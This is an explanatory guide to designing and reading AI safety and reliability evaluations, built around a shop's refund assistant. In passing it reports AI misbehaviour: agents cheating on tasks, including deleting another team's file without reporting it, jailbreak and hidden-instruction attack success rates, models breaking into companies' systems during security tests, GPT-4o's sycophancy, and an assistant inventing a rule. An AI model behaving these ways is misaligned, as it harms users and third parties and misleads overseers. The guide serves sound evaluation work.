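Two cases are near-duplicates if they depend on the same facts, rule and pressure, even if the names and products differ. For example, a case in which a man claims he has 90 days to return sale shoes that arrived 45 days ago would add almost nothing to the jacket case, just as twenty refund cases from one template are worth far fewer than twenty independent ones. The team can drop the shoe case or rewrite it so that the assistant has to combine two rules.

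Text-similarity software can find possible duplicates, but a person has to decide which to remove. The jacket case and its 24 March version differ by a single date and have opposite answers, so an automatic filter would probably delete one of the most useful comparisons in the set. It makes sense to search for duplicates only among the neutral cases, and then keep or remove each one together with all its versions.

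### Piloting on several models

In a pilot, the team runs every version several times on a few assistants. Suppose the current refund assistant handles the neutral jacket case correctly in ten of ten runs and the version with the false claim in six. With a cheaper model the results are nine and two, and with a model from another company they are ten and nine. The pair works well because the neutral case is easy for all three and the false claim separates them clearly.

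Exam designers describe these properties with item response theory. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a system passes a case:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the system's ability, here its resistance to pressure, and b is the difficulty of the case. When the two are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. The table gives three invented cases and their pass rates for a weak, an average and a strong system.

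| Case | b | a | Weak (θ = −1) | Average (θ = 0) | Strong (θ = 1) | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 0 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Far too hard | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 55% | 0.01 |

The last column, a² × P × (1 − P), measures how much a case helps to estimate the ability of an average system. A hundred cases that are far too hard, or a hundred ambiguous ones, would help about as much as a single well-matched case.

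A pass rate alone can't distinguish an ambiguous case from a fair one of medium difficulty, since the average system passes both half the time. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the ambiguous example "What is a capital of Georgia?", for which Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct. They fitted the formula to thousands of answers from people and to the answers of ten models, and found that some sets were no longer adversarial. On Bamboogle, a set of questions meant to be hard for models, the better models outperformed the better people.

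A refund team with three or four assistants can't estimate a and b precisely for each case, but it can look for warning signs. If every assistant fails even the neutral version of a case, the recorded answer may be wrong. If weak assistants pass a case more often than strong ones, the strong ones may be responding to an ambiguity that the writer missed. Cases that every assistant passes don't help the team compare its current assistants, but it should keep some of them because a later version might fail them.

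*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fail. One model rewrote each of 45 starting prompts up to five times, stopping when a panel of three judges, or a fourth model if they split, marked Llama's answer as a failure. All 45 prompts ended in a confirmed failure. This isn't surprising, because Khandelwal chose a weak target on purpose, but it means the test can't distinguish Llama from a worse model, which could not have scored lower.

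Allowing five attempts also hides differences between systems. If attempts were independent, a system that failed half of them would fail at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, and a system that failed 90% of them would almost always do so. Khandelwal therefore recommends also reporting the number of attempts. Instruction-following prompts took 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 for reasoning and tool use, although these averages seem to come from only the first 30 prompts.

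Some of the failures may also be unfair. One starting prompt is a request for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The small model wrote several paragraphs, which two judges failed and one passed. A person could reasonably take the prompt to mean a short summary followed by a long explanation. Only Khandelwal had checked the descriptions of correct behaviour.

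### Why keeping only the failures misleads

If a team keeps only the cases that the assistant failed in a pilot, the assistant can fail fewer of them on the next run without having improved. Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of failing each of 100 cases on any run. It will fail about 20 in the pilot, but only about 4 of those 20 when the team runs them again. A team that had rewritten the assistant's instructions between the two runs would believe it had repaired 16 faults, even though the chance of failing each case was still 20%.

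Fresh runs expose that mistake, but they don't help when the failures are stable. Suppose assistants A and B each fail the same 20 of their 100 cases on every run and pass the other 80. Their failures are unrelated, so about four cases fail for both. If the team keeps only the 20 cases that A fails, A will score 0% and B about 80% on every run, although they are equally good.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to benchmarks that consist of one model's failures. A new model can reach the top by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the benchmark leaves out cases that the new model gets wrong but the original got right. It also leaves out whatever the original model did well, even if the task depends on it. They prefer ordinary tests with harder, more carefully checked items, but they see a place for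 occasional contests that measure how difficult it is to find valid cases that defeat each system. Such contests treat all the systems alike.

Experiments support much of the objection. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with 18 models, each time removing the items that were easy for the filtering model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and a model's score fell more if it shared a base with the filtering model. The remaining items were also more likely to be ones on which human annotators had disagreed, so filtering for difficulty partly selects for bad questions.

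Looking for failures is still worthwhile, because a refund team can't repair a fault it has never seen. Finding faults takes creativity, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found even non-experts remarkably creative at writing items meant to fool a model but not another person. The problem comes from using the resulting failures to estimate a failure rate or compare systems.

Using several models in the pilot reduces the bias against any one of them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this with stored results from a programming benchmark, keeping only the tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower on those tasks than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.39 points. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered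 legal multiple-choice questions to stop models from guessing the answers from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, the filtering model, got 20.4% of the remaining items right with the question hidden, while GPT-5.6 got 51.5%.

Scoring fresh runs also helps, but only partly. When Li scored the panel members on answers to a different format of the same tasks, which had played no part in the selection, the penalty with eight models fell to 1.24 points, about a third of what it had been. Because the format changed, a team that repeats its cases unchanged might see a different reduction.

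The best protection is a group of unselected controls. Suppose 80 pairs with false claims pass the human check. Before the pilot, the team draws 40 at random, which happen to include the jacket pair, and commits to keeping them whatever the results. Fresh runs on these 40 give a fair estimate of how often the assistant fails on the kind of case the team writes. The team can select cases that several assistants failed from the other 40 and report them separately. If the pilot reveals broken cases, the team can still remove them, but it has to look for mistakes among the passes as carefully as among the failures. Otherwise it will mostly delete failures, and the score will rise even though the assistant hasn't improved.

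### Freezing the set

The team then freezes the set by saving a numbered version that nobody edits. For the jacket pair, this version includes both messages, the order record, the policy with its Christmas rule, the expected results and the marking instructions. If somebody later finds a mistake, the team corrects it in a new version and runs every system it wants to compare on that version.

The test also has to freeze the date. If it uses the computer's real clock, the 24 March version will be correct for only a few more days. From 24 April the refund is no longer due, and an assistant that rightly refuses it will fail the test.

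### Planting known faults

A frozen set can contain realistic, fair and varied cases and still miss the faults that matter. Programmers check for this directly with mutation testing. They put small artificial faults into a program, run the tests on each faulty copy, and calculate the share of faults that make a test fail (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). *AgentAssay* (2026) extends the method to AI agents, for example by deleting a random instruction from the prompt.

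The refund team could make ten copies of its assistant, each with one fault. One copy has no 30-day rule for sale items, another skips the identity check, and a third reads the purchase date as the delivery date. The copy without the 30-day rule may well accept the customer's 90-day figure and refund the jacket. If it does, the pair has detected the fault.

Because answers vary from run to run, one new failure is not enough to count as a detection. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) ran each test three times on the original and on the faulty copy and took the majority result. Even with this method, an unaltered assistant that fails each case 20% of the time will fail about 6 cases out of 60. The team should run the unaltered assistant twice to see how much the results differ by chance, and count a fault as detected only if it causes a clearly larger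 change.

Detecting seven of the ten planted faults does not mean the set would catch 70% of real ones, because the team chose which faults to plant. The three missed faults are more useful. For each one, someone should check whether the fault changed the assistant's behaviour at all. Deleting the 30-day rule from the instructions may have no effect if the assistant can still find it on a help page. If the behaviour did change, the set has a gap, and the team can write new cases for the next version.

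Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted faults in ten multi-agent systems. Their baseline test suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, such as a deleted rule against using a certain tool, and caught only 19% to 28% of them. That makes sense because a system that has lost a restriction can still do everything it did before. If somebody deletes the rule that a manager must approve refunds above £200, every legitimate refund still goes through, and only a test case in which the assistant should stop and ask for approval will reveal the missing rule.

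## Comparing results with a baseline

Once the refund team has run its assistant on the new test set, somebody will compare the result with the old 97% and ask whether the assistant has got worse. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any safety evaluation actually measured and which claims that supports. The answers depend on which of three comparisons the team is making.

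| Comparison | What differs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| New test set against the baseline set | The cases | A statement about which conditions the tests contain |
| One system with and without a pressure | The pressure | An estimate of how much that pressure lowers the pass rate |
| One system against another | The system | A statement about which does better on these cases |

### Which conditions the new set adds

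The refund team's baseline set, the ordinary test set it already had, is the 400 generated cases from 20 templates. To compare it with the new set, two people read every case and label any pressure it contains. They might get these counts, which are invented:

| Pressure | Baseline cases | Baseline templates | New cases | New situations | New harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 19 | 290 | 170 | – |
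| Missing or contradictory information | 20 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Confident false premises | 8 | 3 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Repeated pushback | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Urgency or incentives | 12 | 2 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Faulty tool results | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Instructions embedded in documents | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The 290 new cases without pressure are the neutral halves of the matched pairs. The columns for templates and situations matter because 20 cases from one template may provide little more evidence than a single case.

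The old 97% result didn't measure the assistant's performance under three of the six pressures, because the baseline set had no cases that contained them. It was also weak evidence about false premises, which appeared in only eight cases. If the assistant failed 5% of the time when a customer misquoted the policy, eight cases would have only a one in three chance of including a failure.

The table describes only the tests, so its counts would be the same whether the assistant handled every argumentative customer perfectly or gave in to all of them.

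The team should keep reporting the baseline score separately from the score on pressured cases, so that it can still compare this month's assistant with last month's. Suppose the assistant passes 232 of the 290 pressured cases, or 80%. Adding those cases to the baseline set would lower the pass rate on the team's dashboard from 97% to 90%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The difference between 97% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of pressure alone. The new cases involve different situations, and different people wrote and checked them, so they might have been harder even without the pressure. To isolate the effect of pressure, the team has to compare each pressured case with its own neutral version.

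### How much pushback lowers the pass rate

The pushback slice has 50 matched pairs of conversations, each about a different request that the assistant should refuse. In the pressured version, the customer disputes the refusal four times without adding any facts. In the neutral version, she follows up with four harmless questions instead, such as how late the shop is open. Staff mark all 100 conversations.

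The harmless questions keep the two versions the same length. Without them, the extra replies alone would give the assistant more chances to fail, as the extra stages did in Sehwag and colleagues' experiment.

These are the results for the 50 pairs:

| | Passes with pushback | Fails with pushback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the neutral version | 38 | 10 | 48 |
| Fails the neutral version | 1 | 1 | 2 |
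| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

The assistant passed 96% of the neutral cases and 78% of the pressured ones, a drop of 18 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on the pairs whose result changed:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of pairs that went from pass to fail (10), c is the number that went from fail to pass (1), and n is the number of pairs (50). The standard error is 0.061, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 30 points. The drop in the pass rate under pushback could therefore be fairly small or very serious.

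Pairing hardly improves the precision here. If the team had treated the two versions as unrelated groups, the interval would have been about 5 to 31 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the assistant tends to fail the same situations in both versions, and this assistant failed only two neutral cases. Pairing mainly helps by ruling out differences in the situations as an explanation for the drop.

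McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain the changes in paired results like these. It excludes the 39 pairs that had the same result twice. If pushback had no effect, each of the other 11 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to one would then be 24 in 2,048, so p = 0.012.

Taken alone, that is fairly strong evidence. But the team has six slices. If it tests each one at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 26%, even when none of the pressures matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. The pushback result does not meet this stricter threshold.

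These results don't show that pushback is harmless. The best estimate is still a drop of 18 points, and a different outcome in a single pair could have made the result significant. With 11 changes for the worse and one for the better, p would have been 0.006. The choice of test can also change the conclusion, since a common approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.007 for the actual results, which is below the threshold. The team should therefore choose the test before it sees any results.

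The team should then write another 50 pairs and test only pushback on them. Because this would be a single test chosen in advance, the ordinary 5% threshold would apply.

Staff can learn more by reading the pairs that changed. If the assistant usually gives in at the fourth objection, handing the conversation to a person after the third might prevent most failures. They should also check the 20 harmless controls, because an assistant that ignored every objection would show no drop on the 50 pairs.

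### From the pushback slice to live conversations

The 78% is not a forecast for live use, because every conversation behind it contains heavy pushback. If 30% of live conversations contained such pushback, and the rest were like the neutral cases, the expected pass rate would be:

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 78% = 90.6%

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points. The team also has to estimate the share of conversations that contain heavy pushback, assumed here to be 30%. If staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations and found heavy pushback in 60, the 95% interval for the share would be about 24% to 36%. Across that range, the expected pass rate changes by only about one point in either direction, so a small sample of logs is enough. Before launch, the team has no logs and should try several values. The expected pass rate is 94.2% if 10% of conversations contain heavy pushback and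 87% if half of them do.

The 96% is a bigger worry, because the assistant passed only 80% of runs on the 50 cases from the trial with real customers. If live requests are more like those cases, and pushback still lowers the pass rate by 18 points, the expected pass rate is 80 − 0.3 × 18 = 74.6%. The two forecasts differ by 16 points, but in both, pushback lowers the overall rate by 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. The team can probably trust this estimate of the drop more than either forecast of the pass rate.

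Even the 5.4 points may not carry over exactly. The 30% should include only customers who argue about as persistently as those in the slice, since one mild objection probably does less harm. The slice also contains only requests the assistant should refuse, so it doesn't show what happens when a customer argues about a refund the assistant would pay anyway.

A team that does the same calculation for all six pressures can add up the extra failures only if the pressures act separately. If urgency has already made the assistant skip an identity check, pushback can't make the same conversation fail again. Two pressures together may also cause failures that neither causes alone.

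### When two failure rates are comparable

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), examines when such comparisons are sound. It focuses on the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a system to comply, but most of its argument applies to any failure rate. The paper compares the problem to a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new treatment was better. Published attack success rates often have a similar mismatch in what they measure.

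Two rates are comparable only if both tests have the same goals, allow the same number of attempts at each goal, and use a judge that has the same false positive and false negative rates on both systems.

The cases being compared have to represent the same kinds of request, and complying with them has to be a real failure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Without any attack, models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless used the high success rate in this category as evidence that attacks could easily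 get around the policy.

The refund team would make the same mistake if it compared one assistant on late returns with another on damaged goods, or counted a refund as a failure when the customer was entitled to it.

A method can seem better than its baseline because it was given more attempts. One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examine compared two ways of getting Llama 2, an older Meta model, to comply with harmful requests. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the existing one 31%. But the new method's rate was based on 392 answers to each request, from which another model picked the most promising, while the existing method's rate was based on only one final answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

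Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of the 160 requests 50 times to a small Llama 2 model, without any attack and with a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as a success. In the earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of some attacks comes from repetition.

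The number of attempts per case can reverse a ranking, even when every system gets the same number. Suppose assistant A always fails 20% of the cases and always passes the rest, while assistant B has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any case. With one attempt per case, A fails 20% of the cases and B fails about 5%. With ten attempts, if a single failed attempt counts as failing the case, A still fails 20% but B fails about 40%.

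The single-attempt rate is more useful for ordinary customers, who mostly ask once, but the ten-attempt rate is closer to the real risk from a fraudster who can open ten chats. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends reporting how the chance of failure varies across cases, because readers can then work out the rate for any number of attempts. The refund team can report this variation only if it saves the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments partly because the saved data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

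A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make equal failure rates look different. Suppose two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests, and a judge marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured compliance rates can still be 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flagged 16% of its acceptable answers, but caught 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flagged 30% of its acceptable answers. The formula for judge errors given earlier produces both measured rates.

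Chouldechova and colleagues cite research that found Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of answering safely that judges often mistook for compliance, though they rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks can cause similar errors. For example, a string of nonsense characters may lead a model to give a confused answer that a judge mistakes for a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for every system and attack method.

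The same problem can affect a comparison of one assistant with and without pressure. A wrong concession may be harder for a judge to spot in a long argument than in a short, polite exchange. If the judge misses more failures in the pressured versions, the comparison will understate the effect of pushback. The refund team avoided this by having staff mark both versions.

### Comparing two refund assistants

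Suppose the team also runs a cheaper model on the 50 pushback pairs, with the same instructions, tools, human graders and number of attempts.

| Assistant | Neutral cases passed | Pressured cases passed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 48 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 18 points |
| Cheaper model | 40 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 12 points |

The cheaper model passed fewer cases in both versions, but it would seem to resist pushback better if the team reported only the drops. An assistant that already fails many neutral cases has fewer passes to lose. The pass rate under pressure therefore matters more than the drop for choosing between the models. The drop is more useful for deciding what to fix in an assistant the team already has.

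The current model passed five more pressured cases, a lead of 10 points. Because both models answered the same cases, the team can use the paired method again. Suppose the current model passed nine cases that the cheaper model failed, and failed four that the cheaper model passed. The 95% interval for the current model's lead is then about −4 to 24 points, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.27. The results are compatible with a large advantage for the current model or a small one for the cheaper model. A team that needs to choose now could reasonably stay with the current model, but it shouldn't claim the test showed that model is better under pushback.

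### How the test setup changes a score

The software that connects a model to a test can greatly change the model's score, even when the test cases are identical. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, turn-based games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

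In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The setup also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. When testers raised the effort from low to maximum, the score with the standard setup rose from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapted setup, the score was already 98.0% at low effort and stayed between 98% and 100%. Someone who tested only with the standard setup would have concluded that the model needed a lot of reasoning to do well.

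ARC Prize reports the two results separately because the standard setup shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, while the adapted setup shows how well a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score shows neither of these things.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI used its own test setup to support its claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's model. The model had scored only 7.8% in the official setup because the test discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair.

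OpenAI's argument is stronger for the refund team. The team will deploy a whole application, so it should test each model with the memory, tools and instructions it would have in the shop. If two models need different instructions to work well, giving them the same ones could lead the team to reject the better assistant. When the setups differ, the team can draw conclusions only about the two assistants, because the test can't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

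Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can change scores on coding benchmarks by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Similarly, if the shop's order lookup times out more often on a busy afternoon, whichever assistant the team tests then will look worse. The team can avoid this by alternating between the assistants and giving both the same time limits.

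### Reading a public ranking

Public rankings compare many more models than the refund team could test itself. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

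These are the scores for nine of the 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios, because a 62-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

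It is much weaker evidence about models with similar scores. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that interval, but it is also uncertain, so the order of the two models is doubtful. Comparing them scenario by scenario, as the refund team did with its cases, might settle the question. Running the same scenarios many more times would help less, because it would add no new situations. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments, according to Faisal, so they may provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones.

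An average over so few scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and a model that always cheats in that one scenario and never elsewhere would score 4%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem with either model, even if it ranked near the top.

The scores don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday use, either. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure a hazard, and the average weights them equally, however often similar situations occur in practice. To forecast that rate, a company would need to know how common such situations are in its own work, just as the refund team had to estimate how many of its customers argue. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders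 can less easily judge whether the scenarios are realistic or the marking is fair.

Cheating rates from another tester may not be comparable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses a language model to find such actions and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some. If a model had a lower cheating rate in the institute's tests than in Gray Swan's, the reason could be different tasks, a different definition of cheating or missed cases.

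A model that ranks high on this test also won't necessarily rank high on others. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places on the cheating test. The refund assistant reads receipts customers upload, so it needs to do well on both.

The number of attempts also matters. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, people trying to break Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 11.4% of attempts. Faisal gives an attack success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts for the same model on the hidden-instruction test. If each of 15 independent attempts had an 11.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. The two tests also used different attacks, so this calculation doesn't fully reconcile the figures.

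The refund team can use the tracker to choose two or three models worth testing. It should then run each model in the team's own application, on situations where the assistant could, for example, mark a return as inspected when nobody has opened the parcel.

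## Why coverage and a high pass rate do not show safety

Suppose the refund assistant gets a perfect score on one slice of 50 cases. In each case, an uploaded receipt contains a line telling the assistant to approve the claim, and the assistant ignores it. The team knows only that the assistant ignored these 50 lines once each. The manager writes in the release notes that the assistant is safe from instructions hidden in documents, but that claim depends on several more assumptions, most of them doubtful.

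### What a clean result rules out

A system that fails occasionally can easily pass 50 test cases. If the cases are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 50.

To find out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, the team looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

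(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
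| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases. Marking them at two minutes each would take staff 1,000 hours. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Few shops need that much certainty about a mistaken £40 refund, but they might want it for an assistant that could give a customer's address to a stranger.

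The bound holds only for independent cases drawn at random from real use. The 50 receipts come from 20 situations, so they are not independent. If cases from the same situation always had the same result, the team would have only 20 observations, and the bound would be 14%. Earlier, the team could use the way failures clustered in templates to estimate how alike its cases were. With no failures, it can't make that estimate, so it should report both bounds, 5.8% and 14%.

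Staff invented the receipts, so the bound applies at most to other receipts the same staff would invent in the same way. Real customers might upload such receipts very rarely, or in forms nobody on the team has thought of. Writing 30,000 more would make the estimate for invented receipts very precise, but it wouldn't show how the system handles real ones. People who want to defeat a system can also change their approach when one attempt fails, so results on a fixed set of cases can't put a limit on how often they will eventually succeed.

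Finally, the bound covers only the failures the marking detects. In the sample staff checked earlier, the team's judge caught 5 of 14 real failures, or 36%. If the same judge had found no failures in 300 independent cases, the upper bound would be 1.0% / 0.36, or about 2.8%. Even this bound is optimistic, because 14 failures are too few to measure the judge's accuracy well.

### Failures that appear only on repetition

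An assistant with a 1% chance of failing a particular case has a 99% chance of passing if the team runs the case once. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A shop that gets the same kind of request every day will therefore probably see a failure that did not occur in testing. This applies only to failures that vary from run to run, since repeating a case that the assistant always passes reveals no failures.

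*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts an idea from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. The method sends a model the same prompt many times and varies the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Broadwater tested four older models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk such as fraud and privacy violations. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, the least random setting, much as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same setting.

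In the short test, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the long test, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the long test.

Repetition explains only some of this. The short test gave half credit to answers that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request but didn't directly help with it either, while the long test counted them as failures. They made up 14.1% of Gemma's answers. With half credit for them, Gemma would have scored about 0.88 in the long test, still well below 0.978. More runs make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Something else, perhaps the marking, probably differed between the two tests.

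The fall in the share of prompts with no failures is more convincing because it is expected mathematically. A prompt with a 1% chance of failure per run has only about a 3% chance of failing at least once in three runs. The main lesson of the experiment therefore holds, although the comparison of scores exaggerates it.

How much less safe Gemma was than GPT-OSS depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful answers count, its failure rate is 1.3%, compared with 5.4% for Gemma. A language model graded the responses, and Broadwater checked only 100 of its verdicts by hand.

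All four models still failed some of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting. GPT-OSS failed more often there (about 8%) than at 0.8 (about 3%), so a team can't assume that temperature 0 is the safest setting.

Repeated runs can be cheap. Broadwater estimates that running and marking 225 prompts costs about $0.06 per model with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The estimated failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Testing an assistant that looks up orders and holds long conversations would cost more, but the refund team could probably afford 20 runs of each case where a mistake would be serious.

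Broadwater also multiplies the failure rates by the number of requests, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma. That forecast applies only if all of a service's users send requests like the ones in the test, but nearly all of a shop's customers just want a refund.

### Full coverage can still miss faults

The team's coverage table, which counts the cases for each pressure, now has an entry in every row. A full table does not show that the test is good. Software developers have been tempted for decades to make a similar mistake with code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Many companies set a target for it, such as 80%.

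In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether higher coverage means better tests. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, measured how much code each set ran, and used mutation testing to count how many planted faults each set detected. Sets with more coverage detected more faults, but largely because those sets contained more tests. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage were no more strongly correlated with fault detection. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding parts of a program that need more tests, but that developers should not use it as a target for quality.

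One reason is that a test can run a line of code without checking whether the line did the right thing. The refund tests can have the same weakness. Suppose a customer disputes a refusal four times, and the assistant keeps refusing but invents a rule to justify itself. If the test checks only whether money left the account, it counts towards coverage of pushback but doesn't detect the invented rule.

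The analogy has limits. A program has a fixed number of lines, so 80% coverage means that the tests ran 80% of them. Nobody has a complete list of what customers might write, so full coverage of the refund table means only that the test contains the six pressures the team chose. In this respect, coverage is even weaker evidence for a language model application than for ordinary software. The faults in the experiment were also small changes to code, and testing may work differently for language model failures.

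The analogy works best for gaps, because a test can't detect faults in what it leaves out. An empty row in the table is therefore much more informative than a full one.

Even a very large search can leave such a gap, because somebody has to choose what to search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it, because the mistake was in how Anthropic selected the transcripts. The company then searched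 about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the mistake, OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

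The update scored well on OpenAI's prepared evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so the testers had no scores to support their impression. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy, but the release tests didn't cover it. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test, because people often enjoy agreement and flattery. OpenAI thinks the update may have gone wrong partly because its training made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If so, the trial judged the update by user approval, which had also helped cause the fault.

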